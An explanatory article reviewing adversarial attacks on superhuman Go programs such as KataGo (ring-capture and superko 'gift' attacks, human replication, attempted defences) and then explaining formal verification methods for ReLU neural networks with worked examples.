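The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won a few games against other superhuman programs. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Leela Zero used up to 40,000 search visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Its wins are still significant because even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

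People adapted the attack to other programs more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program and the strongest available there. He also captured a ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

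Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

An online essay from early 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, gives the method as a recipe:

1. Build a small group inside the program's area, with just enough room to live.
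2. Let the program surround it, and loosely surround the program's stones in turn.
3. Fill the liberties of the program's surrounding group, even if the race to capture looks lost. The program will often play elsewhere instead of defending.

The recipe does require good general Go skills. The essay estimates that Pelrine was roughly as strong as an international master in chess.

These games are evidence about whether the attack needs unrealistic access to the victim. The adversary trained for about a million games against a frozen copy that it could query at will. Anyone can get such a copy of KataGo, but a company could keep its program private, limit queries and change the network regularly. These precautions would not have stopped Pelrine, who needed neither the victim's network outputs nor many practice games against it. They would hinder the automatic attack much more, judging by its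 low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

### Was KataGo really superhuman?

Latest had not played top professionals, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and added up rating differences from games between programs. By this estimate, Latest plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman from about 128 visits. At 512 visits its rating is about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. The pass attack therefore never beat a superhuman KataGo, while the cyclic attack did so by a wide margin.

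A different objection, in the essay's title, is that a program cannot be superhuman if a strong amateur can reliably beat it. One reader replied that the amateur had relied on a strategy found by a computer, using up to 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The essayist countered that chess players also prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer for their wins.

Much of this dispute is about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play normal Go, but not against people who know about its cyclic weakness. Which of these matters depends on whether the program will face opponents with a reason to look for weaknesses. Although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had previously exploited this one.

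### What the circle of wins means for self-play

Tony Wang, a Go novice who led the work, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games. He also played the pass adversary twice and won by more than 250 points each time. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public and earned a novice's rank. In all these games its search modelled the human opponent as KataGo, which may have weakened it. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the opponent would have helped much, because the adversaries transferred poorly even between some KataGo networks.

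The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and a novice beats the adversary. This relation is non-transitive, so no single rating can describe it. On the standard Elo scale, winning 97.3% of games corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. With KataGo at 4,500 or more, the adversary would be rated above 5,100, far higher than any human. The estimate of KataGo's strength also relies on ratings adding up from one opponent to the next, but only for opponents who were not trained to exploit it.

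The circle also shows that the adversary did not win by being better at Go. A program trained long enough to become stronger than KataGo could beat it, but that program would beat novices too.

Some idealised forms of self-play do lead to unexploitable play. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In two-player games like Go, the exploitability of these averages approaches zero. Without the averaging, play can cycle forever, as when two rock-paper-scissors players respond only to each other's latest move and go from rock to paper to scissors and back.

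Unlike this ideal, KataGo's training never computes a best response. It improves the policy a little at a time with a limited search, against an opponent with nearly the same network and therefore nearly the same errors. If both sides rate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture one, so the error isn't exploited.

Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games such as Go become more transitive as players become more skilled, which suggests that circles of wins should be rare once a program is as strong as KataGo. That may hold for matches between strong all-round players, but such a player can lose to a specialist, even one that is poor at the rest of the game.

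### How the network misjudges a ring

The leading explanation comes from KataGo's developer, David Wu, in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. It could count the liberties of a large group by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, because each liberty enters the total once. In a ring, the total can come back round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has six liberties, the count could go from 6 to 12 to 18, and the group would look very safe.

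A correct method would need to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of games contain large rings that are not already safe for other reasons, so the network gains very little from learning to handle them. He was more than 70% confident that this combination of network design and rare examples was the main cause.

The essay questioned whether miscounting could fully explain the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu answered that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but it does not establish that the network counts in the way he describes. KataGo also receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine, so his theory holds only if the network relies partly on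 its own estimate.

Wang and colleagues made similar edits and examined the network's internal values. In one constructed position, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones broke the ring without changing the score, any group's liberties or the best next moves. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently. The internal values differed most clearly in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26, each of which is a set of values covering the whole board. When the ring was already broken, a comparable edit had no such effect.

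The same channels changed in a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. They are probably involved in the error, but the error may arise earlier in the network, since other measurements began to diverge around layer 21. Another clue is that the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 × 12, the sizes on which it built rings.

Go programs can have this weakness without a convolutional design. The project's researchers trained one with a vision transformer, a network that can directly combine information from distant points. At 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and that after further training the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat it by capturing a ring. Convolutions may still make the mistake easier to learn, but Wu's point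 about rare examples applies to both designs.

In a later comment, on *Beyond the board*, Wu wrote that fights between large groups have enormously many variations. He said self-play explores the normal ones reasonably well, but what the network learns from them does not transfer well enough to fights involving rings. He expects any one adversary to find one or two of the resulting flaws and miss many others. This fits what happened after he added ring positions to KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new adversary, which builds larger and more oblong rings, won 56% of its games against a 2024 KataGo at 65,536 visits.

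## Could the Go programs be patched?

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program on positions from the cyclic attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., AAAI 2025) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training attackers and training defenders, and the other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Newly trained adversaries beat all three versions of the program, mostly by capturing rings of stones again.

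Go looked like a good place to try a defence. The programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well against an adversary doesn't conflict with playing well in general. The weakness was also known in advance and simple enough that a person can explain to a novice how to avoid it.

### What counts as robust

Any Go program will lose to a sufficiently strong player, so a loss alone doesn't show a special weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore use three definitions of robustness.

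A program is human-robust if it never makes a game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. The full definition involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and asks a player of ordinary skill, who doesn't know how the game would have continued, to choose some of the program's moves. If the player would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the program is not human-robust. The observer is needed because the player would otherwise have to guess when a superhuman program was about to blunder. The word "deliberately" excludes lucky habits. For example, beginners sometimes waste moves capturing stones that are already dead and happen to remove a future threat.

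Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more computation per move than the program does. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because an untested attack may need less computation. Repeating the program's own training produces an equal opponent, so an attacker never needs more than the program's training compute to win half the games. An attacker who can copy the weights needs no training, so the definition is informative only if attackers cannot copy them. As in the original attack, the adversaries could query the network but not read its weights.

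Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the program overcomes an adversary as it searches more. The baseline is the program's record against a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. If the program needs more search to beat an adversary than to beat this copy, extra search is not correcting the program's mistakes well.

### Training on known positions

KataGo's developer started 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy, and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of ring. The program played both sides from these positions and learned from the results as usual.

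The same method had already fixed another weakness in KataGo. Early versions mishandled the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening, until the developer added positions from it to the training. Tseng and colleagues' program, which trained without those positions, misplayed the opening and lost a game to the professional Ryan Li. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, reports that the program won a rematch in which Li had agreed to avoid the opening.

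The training also reduced the original cyclic adversary's win rate to 0%. But retraining that adversary against the defended KataGo raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. Tseng and colleagues do not state how many visits KataGo used for the 92% figure, and adversaries' win rates fall as KataGo searches more. Against KataGo's December 2023 network, the cyclic adversary they describe in detail won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

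In February 2024, the developer added positions from this adversary and from another new one, described below. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older adversary against the May 2024 network, producing the larger-ring adversary mentioned earlier. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and more than half at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 1,024 visits. This last stage of training took 293 V100-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May network.

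Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the earlier programs by hand, also learned to copy the new attacks. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes his games against the December network. He needed more than 20 attempts to make the first of the new cyclic attacks work at 512 visits. He eventually disguised it by playing his last threat to the ring as a move that also made a valuable capture elsewhere. The larger ring was easier, and he won on his third attempt against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

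### The gift attack

The other new adversary did not use rings. It exploited a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board. The attack has four steps:

1. KataGo places a stone next to a single stone of its own, so that the adversary can capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one.
3. KataGo would now like to capture that one stone in return, but this would restore the board to its state before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
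4. The adversary uses the time it has gained to make a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life.

In a sample game in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It offered the gift at move 344, and the adversary's group at the top of the board came back to life. KataGo still seemed ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost by 10.5 points.

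The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. The rule decides very few ordinary games, so self-play probably did little to teach the network when it matters. KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge these positions too, so the defence against rings did not cause the flaw.

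The gift adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network becomes superhuman at 64 visits. Training the adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. But the adversary's win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could reproduce the attack only when KataGo used a single visit.

This is probably because the harm from a gift comes a small, fixed number of moves later, so a slightly deeper search will find it. The attack works only if the victim searches the area enough to consider the gift but not enough to see what follows. With a ring, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. KataGo was therefore fairly robust to the gift attack in terms of search, but not by the other two definitions, since the attack took little compute to train and a person would not offer the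 stones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had trained it against attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to find attacks faster by automating both attack and defense. They started with the undefended Latest network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against the current adversary, then the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would still play normal Go well.

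The defence worked well against adversaries that the victim had met. At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against the latest adversary, though rarely all of them, and could still beat the earlier ones. But the next adversary usually learned to win, at least when the victim used 16 visits or fewer.

After nine rounds, the final adversary beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also report a 90% win rate, again without giving the number of visits. Training the adversary took 26% as much compute as training the victim. The adversary also won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096 against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, so the two defences had left some of the same weaknesses.

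The final victim was also a slightly weaker player than the undefended Latest network, which beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Losing to a strong opponent would therefore not be enough to reveal a hidden flaw in the victim, but the final adversary's wins are evidence of one because it still won by capturing rings.

An outside attacker would not have access to the victims from earlier rounds, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against the final victim alone. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. It still learned to use them, through a new trap built from bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It is normally a safe connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other. The adversary led the victim to build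 these joints into a ring, surrounded the ring and then threatened to split a joint. The victim connected the joint, which filled the ring's last liberty, and lost the whole ring.

This attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on this defence. The other new adversary, which passes for its first few moves, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Nine rounds of defence had protected well against both attacks at 4,096 visits, but hardly at all at 512.

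### Who pays more, the attacker or the defender?

Most of the defender's compute in the 26% comparison went into learning Go, so that figure alone doesn't show that attacking takes less compute than defending. Of the roughly 28,300 V100-days that Tseng and colleagues attribute to the final victim, 21,681 went into training Latest before the defence began. Most of the rest, 5,114 V100-days, went into training the nine adversaries that the victim practised against. That is about 18 times the 282 V100-days spent training the victim itself over the nine rounds.

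Defending against a known attack therefore takes little effort, but finding the next one takes a lot. The defender still has the harder task, since it must find many attacks while an attacker needs only one that works. A defender who waits for attackers to reveal their methods avoids most of that work but loses games in the meantime.

Tseng and colleagues suggest strengthening the defense by finding varied attacks more efficiently or by getting the program to learn more from each one. They also suggest letting a deployed program keep learning while someone attacks it. All the adversaries in the study trained against programs that had stopped learning, so the results don't show how well this would work.

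### A different kind of network

As described earlier, cyclic attacks also beat the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, which suggests that convolutions do not cause the weakness. The transformer learned only from its own self-play games, so it could not have inherited the error by imitating a convolutional program.

In an 11 × 11 test position that Black was winning, the transformer program with 512 visits wrongly gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When Tseng and colleagues moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%. They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

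These results rule out convolutions as a necessary cause. They do not show that every architecture will fail, and a transformer with many more than the 16 layers used here might do better. However, if limited depth were the main problem, the transformer should have been less vulnerable on small boards, where the farthest points are closer together, but it was still highly vulnerable on 13 × 13 boards.

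Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause because all the affected programs learned that way, but a later experiment complicates this explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 recorded games of the cyclic adversary, the attack's estimated probability of success was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

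The convolutional network had the weakness even though it was trained without self-play, which suggests that the cause is the rarity of rings in the training games. Rings are presumably rare in human games too. The mixed design seems to help, but recorded games can only test resistance to an old attack. KataGo's adversarially trained networks had also passed that kind of test before retrained adversaries beat them.

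### Why this was not like a software patch

Programmers patch ordinary software by changing the faulty instruction, and the correction applies to every input that reaches that instruction. The hand-written rule against the pass attack worked this way, blocking every pass of a certain kind regardless of the position.

Nobody has found an instruction in KataGo's network that makes it misjudge rings, so the developer could only train the network on examples until its evaluations of those examples improved. Some repair methods for small networks come with a proof that the fault is gone, but this kind of training does not.

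The victims' learning was narrow, and one that had learned to handle one version of the attack often failed against the next. Across the nine rounds, the adversaries varied the group inside the ring, which was very large in one round, small in others and a compact diamond in the last. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the defence is still to capture the inner group before the ring is captured. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would get this right virtually every time.

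The networks did learn something that generalized beyond their training examples. The first four rounds steadily improved the victims' results against a cyclic adversary from outside the experiment, though later rounds brought no further gain. The December 2023 network had not been trained on the bamboo-joint attack, yet lost only 4% of games to it at 256 visits. The training evidently helped in positions similar to the examples, but those did not include all rings.

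### Dearer and weaker attacks

*Beyond the board*, the project's 2024 summary, states that the new attacks required more training compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The table compares these attacks, and its compute column gives each adversary's total training compute, including any inherited from earlier adversaries, as a share of the compute used to train the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Adversary | Compute | Adversary's win rate |
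|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (Latest) | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo joint | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
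| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The defences made the networks lose less often at high visit counts. The undefended network lost more often at ten million visits than the adversarially trained networks did at 65,536 visits. The adversary that won 65% of its games against the December network built almost the same shape inside every ring, which suggests that fewer shapes still worked against that network.

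The effect on the compute needed for an attack is less clear. The larger-ring adversary took 3,671 V100-days in total, compared with 2,223 for the original, but an attacker who already had an earlier adversary would need only the last 293. The transformer's 467% mainly reflects how little training the transformer had received, and retraining the adversary against it took less compute than training the transformer.

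The failed attacks at high search are also weaker evidence of the victim's robustness than they seem. The bamboo-joint adversary stopped improving against the victim at 4,096 visits after about 1,400 V100-days, but the original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred V100-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search. The final attacker from the nine rounds beat the same victim at 65,536 visits, so there was a successful attack that the bamboo-joint adversary had not found.

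### KataGo since 2024

Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo introduced in May 2024, because the team's modified software did not support them. KataGo's public training website lists several stronger networks released since then, including a much larger one from April 2026. By July 2026, volunteers had contributed over 95 million training games.

KataGo is also moving towards transformers. Its May 2026 release notes mention experimental support for training them. By August, the project had released transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here: better analysis for everyone*. AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, reported fewer misreadings in complicated fights after switching to the strongest of these networks, but it was describing ordinary use and did not mention testing against adversaries.

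As of October 2026, apparently nobody has published an attempt to train a new adversary against any of these later networks, and no published defence has withstood a newly trained adversary. The ratings on KataGo's website don't measure resistance to such an adversary, because they come from games between KataGo networks, where attempts to capture a ring are unlikely.

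## How can a property be proved for every input to a network?

A verifier can prove a property for infinitely many inputs by analyzing whole ranges of values at once. It searches a chosen region of inputs for a counterexample, an input whose output violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

The small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is simple enough to work through with every method. It outputs the absolute value of x. The property to prove is that y ≤ 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1, which is true because y never exceeds 1 in that range.

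### The query

To check this claim, the verifier searches for an x with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same convention for the files that competing verifiers read. Each file specifies what would count as a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

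Katz and colleagues asked whether changing each coordinate of a fixed input by at most δ could change a collision-avoidance network's advisory. For one input, they found a change that altered the advisory at δ = 0.05 and proved that none existed at δ = 0.025. Proofs tend to take longer when δ is larger. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Let z be the sum entering a unit and h its output. The unit is either active, with z ≥ 0 and h = z, or inactive, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. If the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear formulas and inequalities) answers the query quickly. But if n units could be in either state, there are up to 2^n combinations to check. The small network has two undecided units, so there are four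 combinations, although two of them occur only at x = 0.

### Interval bounds

A unit is undecided only if z can take both positive and negative values. Verifiers therefore start by computing a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each z. A unit with l ≥ 0 is always active and a unit with u ≤ 0 is always inactive, so neither needs two cases.

Interval arithmetic finds these limits with the least computation, by replacing every number with a range and working forward through the layers. For the small network, it gives the loose range from earlier, 0 to 2, because it treats the two units as independent. The proof fails because 2 is more than 1.5.

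The error grows with depth because loose ranges in one layer produce even looser ones in the next. The method is sound and takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it is far from complete.

### Reluplex: repairing a trial solution

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' method, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a trial value and then repairs violated limits one at a time. Reluplex does the same but represents each unit by two variables, z and h, whose values may temporarily violate the unit's input-output relation.

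In the example, the equations are z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂. The limits are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5. (Linear solvers work with ≥ instead of >, so they prove the very slightly stronger claim that y < 1.5.) A run could go as follows:

1. Every variable starts at 0, which violates y ≥ 1.5. The solver raises y to 1.5 and, to keep the last equation true, h₁ to 1.5.
2. Now h₁ is 1.5 but z₁ is 0. The solver raises z₁ to 1.5, and x has to follow.
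3. This puts x above its limit. Lowering x and z₁ to 1 makes z₁ and h₁ disagree again.
4. After several such repairs, the solver splits the query into two cases. If unit 1 is active, then x ≥ 0, unit 2 is inactive and y = x ≤ 1. If unit 1 is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and y = −x ≤ 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, so there is no counterexample.

Katz and colleagues let Reluplex repair a unit up to five times before splitting on it, because repairs alone often solve the problem. When they asked whether the same small network could output a value between 0.5 and 1 for some input between 0 and 1, Reluplex found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting.

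Reluplex also tightens the limits as it runs, and this kind of reasoning can settle the query y ≥ 1.5 without a split. Since h₂ is at most 1, h₁ must be at least 0.5, so unit 1 is active and x ≥ 0.5. The same argument for unit 2 gives x ≤ −0.5, which contradicts x ≥ 0.5.

On the collision-avoidance networks, splitting about 10% of the 300 units was often enough to settle the rest. Proving one property for 41 networks still took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and the solver ran out of time on four more networks. That property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The method is complete in exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed, which weakens the guarantee.

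### Mixed-integer programming

Another exact method describes each undecided unit with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) use four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The second and fourth constraints force h = z when a = 1, and the first and third force h = 0 when a = 0. Together, the constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, so general-purpose optimisation software can search for the largest possible y.

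Such software does not usually try every combination of zeros and ones. It first solves an easier problem, called a relaxation, in which a may be any number between 0 and 1. The value of a that leaves the most room for h then gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at z = l and z = u. With l = −1 and u = 1, the two units of the example satisfy h₁ ≤ 0.5(x + 1) and h₂ ≤ 0.5(1 − x). The x terms cancel when the bounds are added, so y ≤ 1. This proves the claim without considering separate cases. Unlike the intervals, the lines express both units in terms of the same x.

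If the relaxed maximum is too high, the software sets one of the variables a to 0 and then to 1, and solves the relaxation again for each case. It can drop a case once its relaxed maximum is low enough.

Tighter limits l and u give a tighter relaxation. If the verifier had only the limits −10 and 10 for both x and −x, the lines would be 0.5(x + 10) and 0.5(10 − x), and would prove only y ≤ 10. Tjeng and colleagues measured how looser limits affect verification time on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they replaced each pair of limits with a symmetric pair, −M and M, wide enough to contain both, the average rose to over an hour.

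Good limits may matter as much as the choice of solver. In Katz and colleagues' tests, a commercial optimiser solved only three of eight simple queries within four hours each, while Reluplex solved each of the eight in at most 93 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, which computes limits much more carefully, was later 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex on digit classifiers. The two comparisons used different networks and tasks, so they do not show whether better limits caused the speedup.

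### Straight-line bounds without a solver

Solving a linear program for every bound is slow in a large network. The CROWN family of verifiers uses the same kind of lines but combines them by simple substitution. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the procedure. For an undecided unit, it relies on

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

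where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Bound propagation starts at the output and works backwards. To get an upper bound on the output, the verifier replaces each h by its upper line if h has a positive weight and by its lower line if the weight is negative. Each line contains a z, which is a weighted sum of values from the layer before, so the verifier substitutes that sum and repeats the step. When it reaches the input, it has a bound of the form y ≤ c·x + d. The maximum of c·x + d over a box of inputs is easy to find, because each input should be at the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive and at the lower end otherwise.

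The same procedure can compute the limits l and u for a hidden unit by starting at that unit instead of the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training, and graphics processors can run many passes at once.

The slope α matters when the verifier needs a lower bound. For the example, the lower lines add up to

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x.

If α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, this proves only y ≥ −1, which is worse than the interval bound of 0. If the slopes are equal, it proves y ≥ 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN, a verifier listed by Ladner and colleagues, adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so stopping early can make the bound looser but never wrong.

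Some true claims cannot be proved with any slope α. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two separate units, for x between −1 and 1, so its output is always 0. The upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second bound the output above by 0.5(x + 1) − αx. Even with the best slope, α = 0.5, this proves only that the output is at most 0.5.

Such gaps can be large in real networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared exact results on small digit classifiers with bounds from the incomplete verifiers of 2017 and 2018. The best bound on the change a network could withstand was less than half the true value, so a network that is safe against changes of 0.1 per pixel might get a certificate for only 0.05. Later bounds are tighter, but bound propagation without splitting is still incomplete.

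### Zonotopes and star sets

Set-based methods work forwards, like interval arithmetic, but use shapes that record how values depend on each other. One such shape, the zonotope, consists of a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the example, x = e₁, where e₁ ranges from −1 to 1, and the two units receive e₁ and −e₁.

A zonotope stays a zonotope when a layer multiplies by weights and adds biases, so that step is exact. A ReLU can bend it into a different shape, and the verifier has to enclose the result in a new zonotope. For z between −1 and 1, the ReLU's graph lies between the parallel lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The verifier describes this band with one new number per unit:

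h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂,
h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃.

In the sum, e₁ cancels and y = 0.5 + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies between 0 and 1. This proves the claim.

Zonotopes are fast to compute with, and one forward pass encloses all outputs. But the band is wider than necessary. At z = −1, for instance, it allows h to be as low as −0.5, which a ReLU never outputs. Comparing a zonotope with a simple limit takes only a few additions, but other comparisons can be hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is equivalent to checking whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases never has a positive output.

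A star set also consists of a centre and directions, but its multipliers can be subject to any list of linear inequalities. This makes an exact method possible, because the verifier can cut the star in two at each undecided unit by adding z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other. In the example, the first unit divides the inputs into 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 0. The second unit is then decided in both parts, and the outputs are y = x and y = −x respectively, both between 0 and 1.

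The exact version can double the number of stars at every undecided unit. A faster version, which is sound but incomplete, keeps a single star and adds h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line from the mixed-integer relaxation. These inequalities enclose a triangle, which is tighter than the zonotope's band, but the verifier must solve linear programs to compute the bounds.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns a fast, incomplete method into a complete one by splitting only where the bounds are too loose. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region. If the bound proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it splits the region and tries each part, until it has proved the property on every part or found a counterexample.

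In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough, even with interval bounds. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so y ≤ 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the other half. The same split also shows that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, because on each half both units are fixed as active or inactive and cancel exactly.

Li and colleagues describe a method that splits the input region into smaller parts. A simple rule is to halve the region's longest side. Another is to multiply each side's width by that input's coefficient in the current bound and halve the side with the largest product, since that input most influences the bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The verifier first searches for a counterexample with an ordinary gradient attack, to avoid spending time trying to prove false claims.

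Splitting the input works best when there are few inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 32 parts for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, but 2^784 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. For images, verifiers usually split on the state of a unit instead. This kind of splitting always ends, because there are finitely many units and the network is linear once all their states are fixed. Input splitting may go on forever if the largest output exactly equals the permitted limit.

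A split on a unit adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, which ordinary bound propagation cannot use directly if z depends on many inputs. α,β-CROWN uses the condition by adding βz to an upper bound, which keeps the bound valid wherever z ≥ 0, for any β ≥ 0. For example, suppose the upper bound is 1 − x, which reaches 2 on the range from −1 to 1, and the condition is x ≥ 0. Adding x, with β = 1, gives a constant bound of 1. This is the correct maximum of 1 − x for x ≥ 0, and the verifier can find it while still calculating over the original box.

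The methods are often used together. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values. For smaller networks, it passes its tight limits to a mixed-integer solver.

### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

All the complete methods may need exponentially many cases, and probably no method can avoid this for every network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, correcting errors in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for solving one such problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

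A proposed solution gives the state of every unit, and a linear program can quickly check whether some input produces those states and breaks the specification. Sälzer and Lange turned logical formulas into networks to show that the problem is as hard as any other in NP.

For example, the formula (A or B) and (not A or not B) is true when exactly one of A and B is true. The network has inputs a and b between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

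Inputs such as 0.3 have no meaning in logic, so the network needs a part that singles out 0 and 1. The absolute-value network, shifted by ½, does this. On the range from 0 to 1, |a − ½| = ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) reaches ½ only at the two ends. For the clause "A or B", the network subtracts ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if both inputs are 0 and 0 if at least one is 1. For "not A or not B", it uses 1 − a and 1 − b in place of a and b, which gives ReLU(a + b − 1). The output is

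F = |a − ½| + |b − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1).

F reaches 1 only if each input is 0 or 1 and both clauses are true. For example, F is 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, and 0 when a = b = 1. A verifier searching for a counterexample to "F stays below 1" is therefore searching for a solution to the formula.

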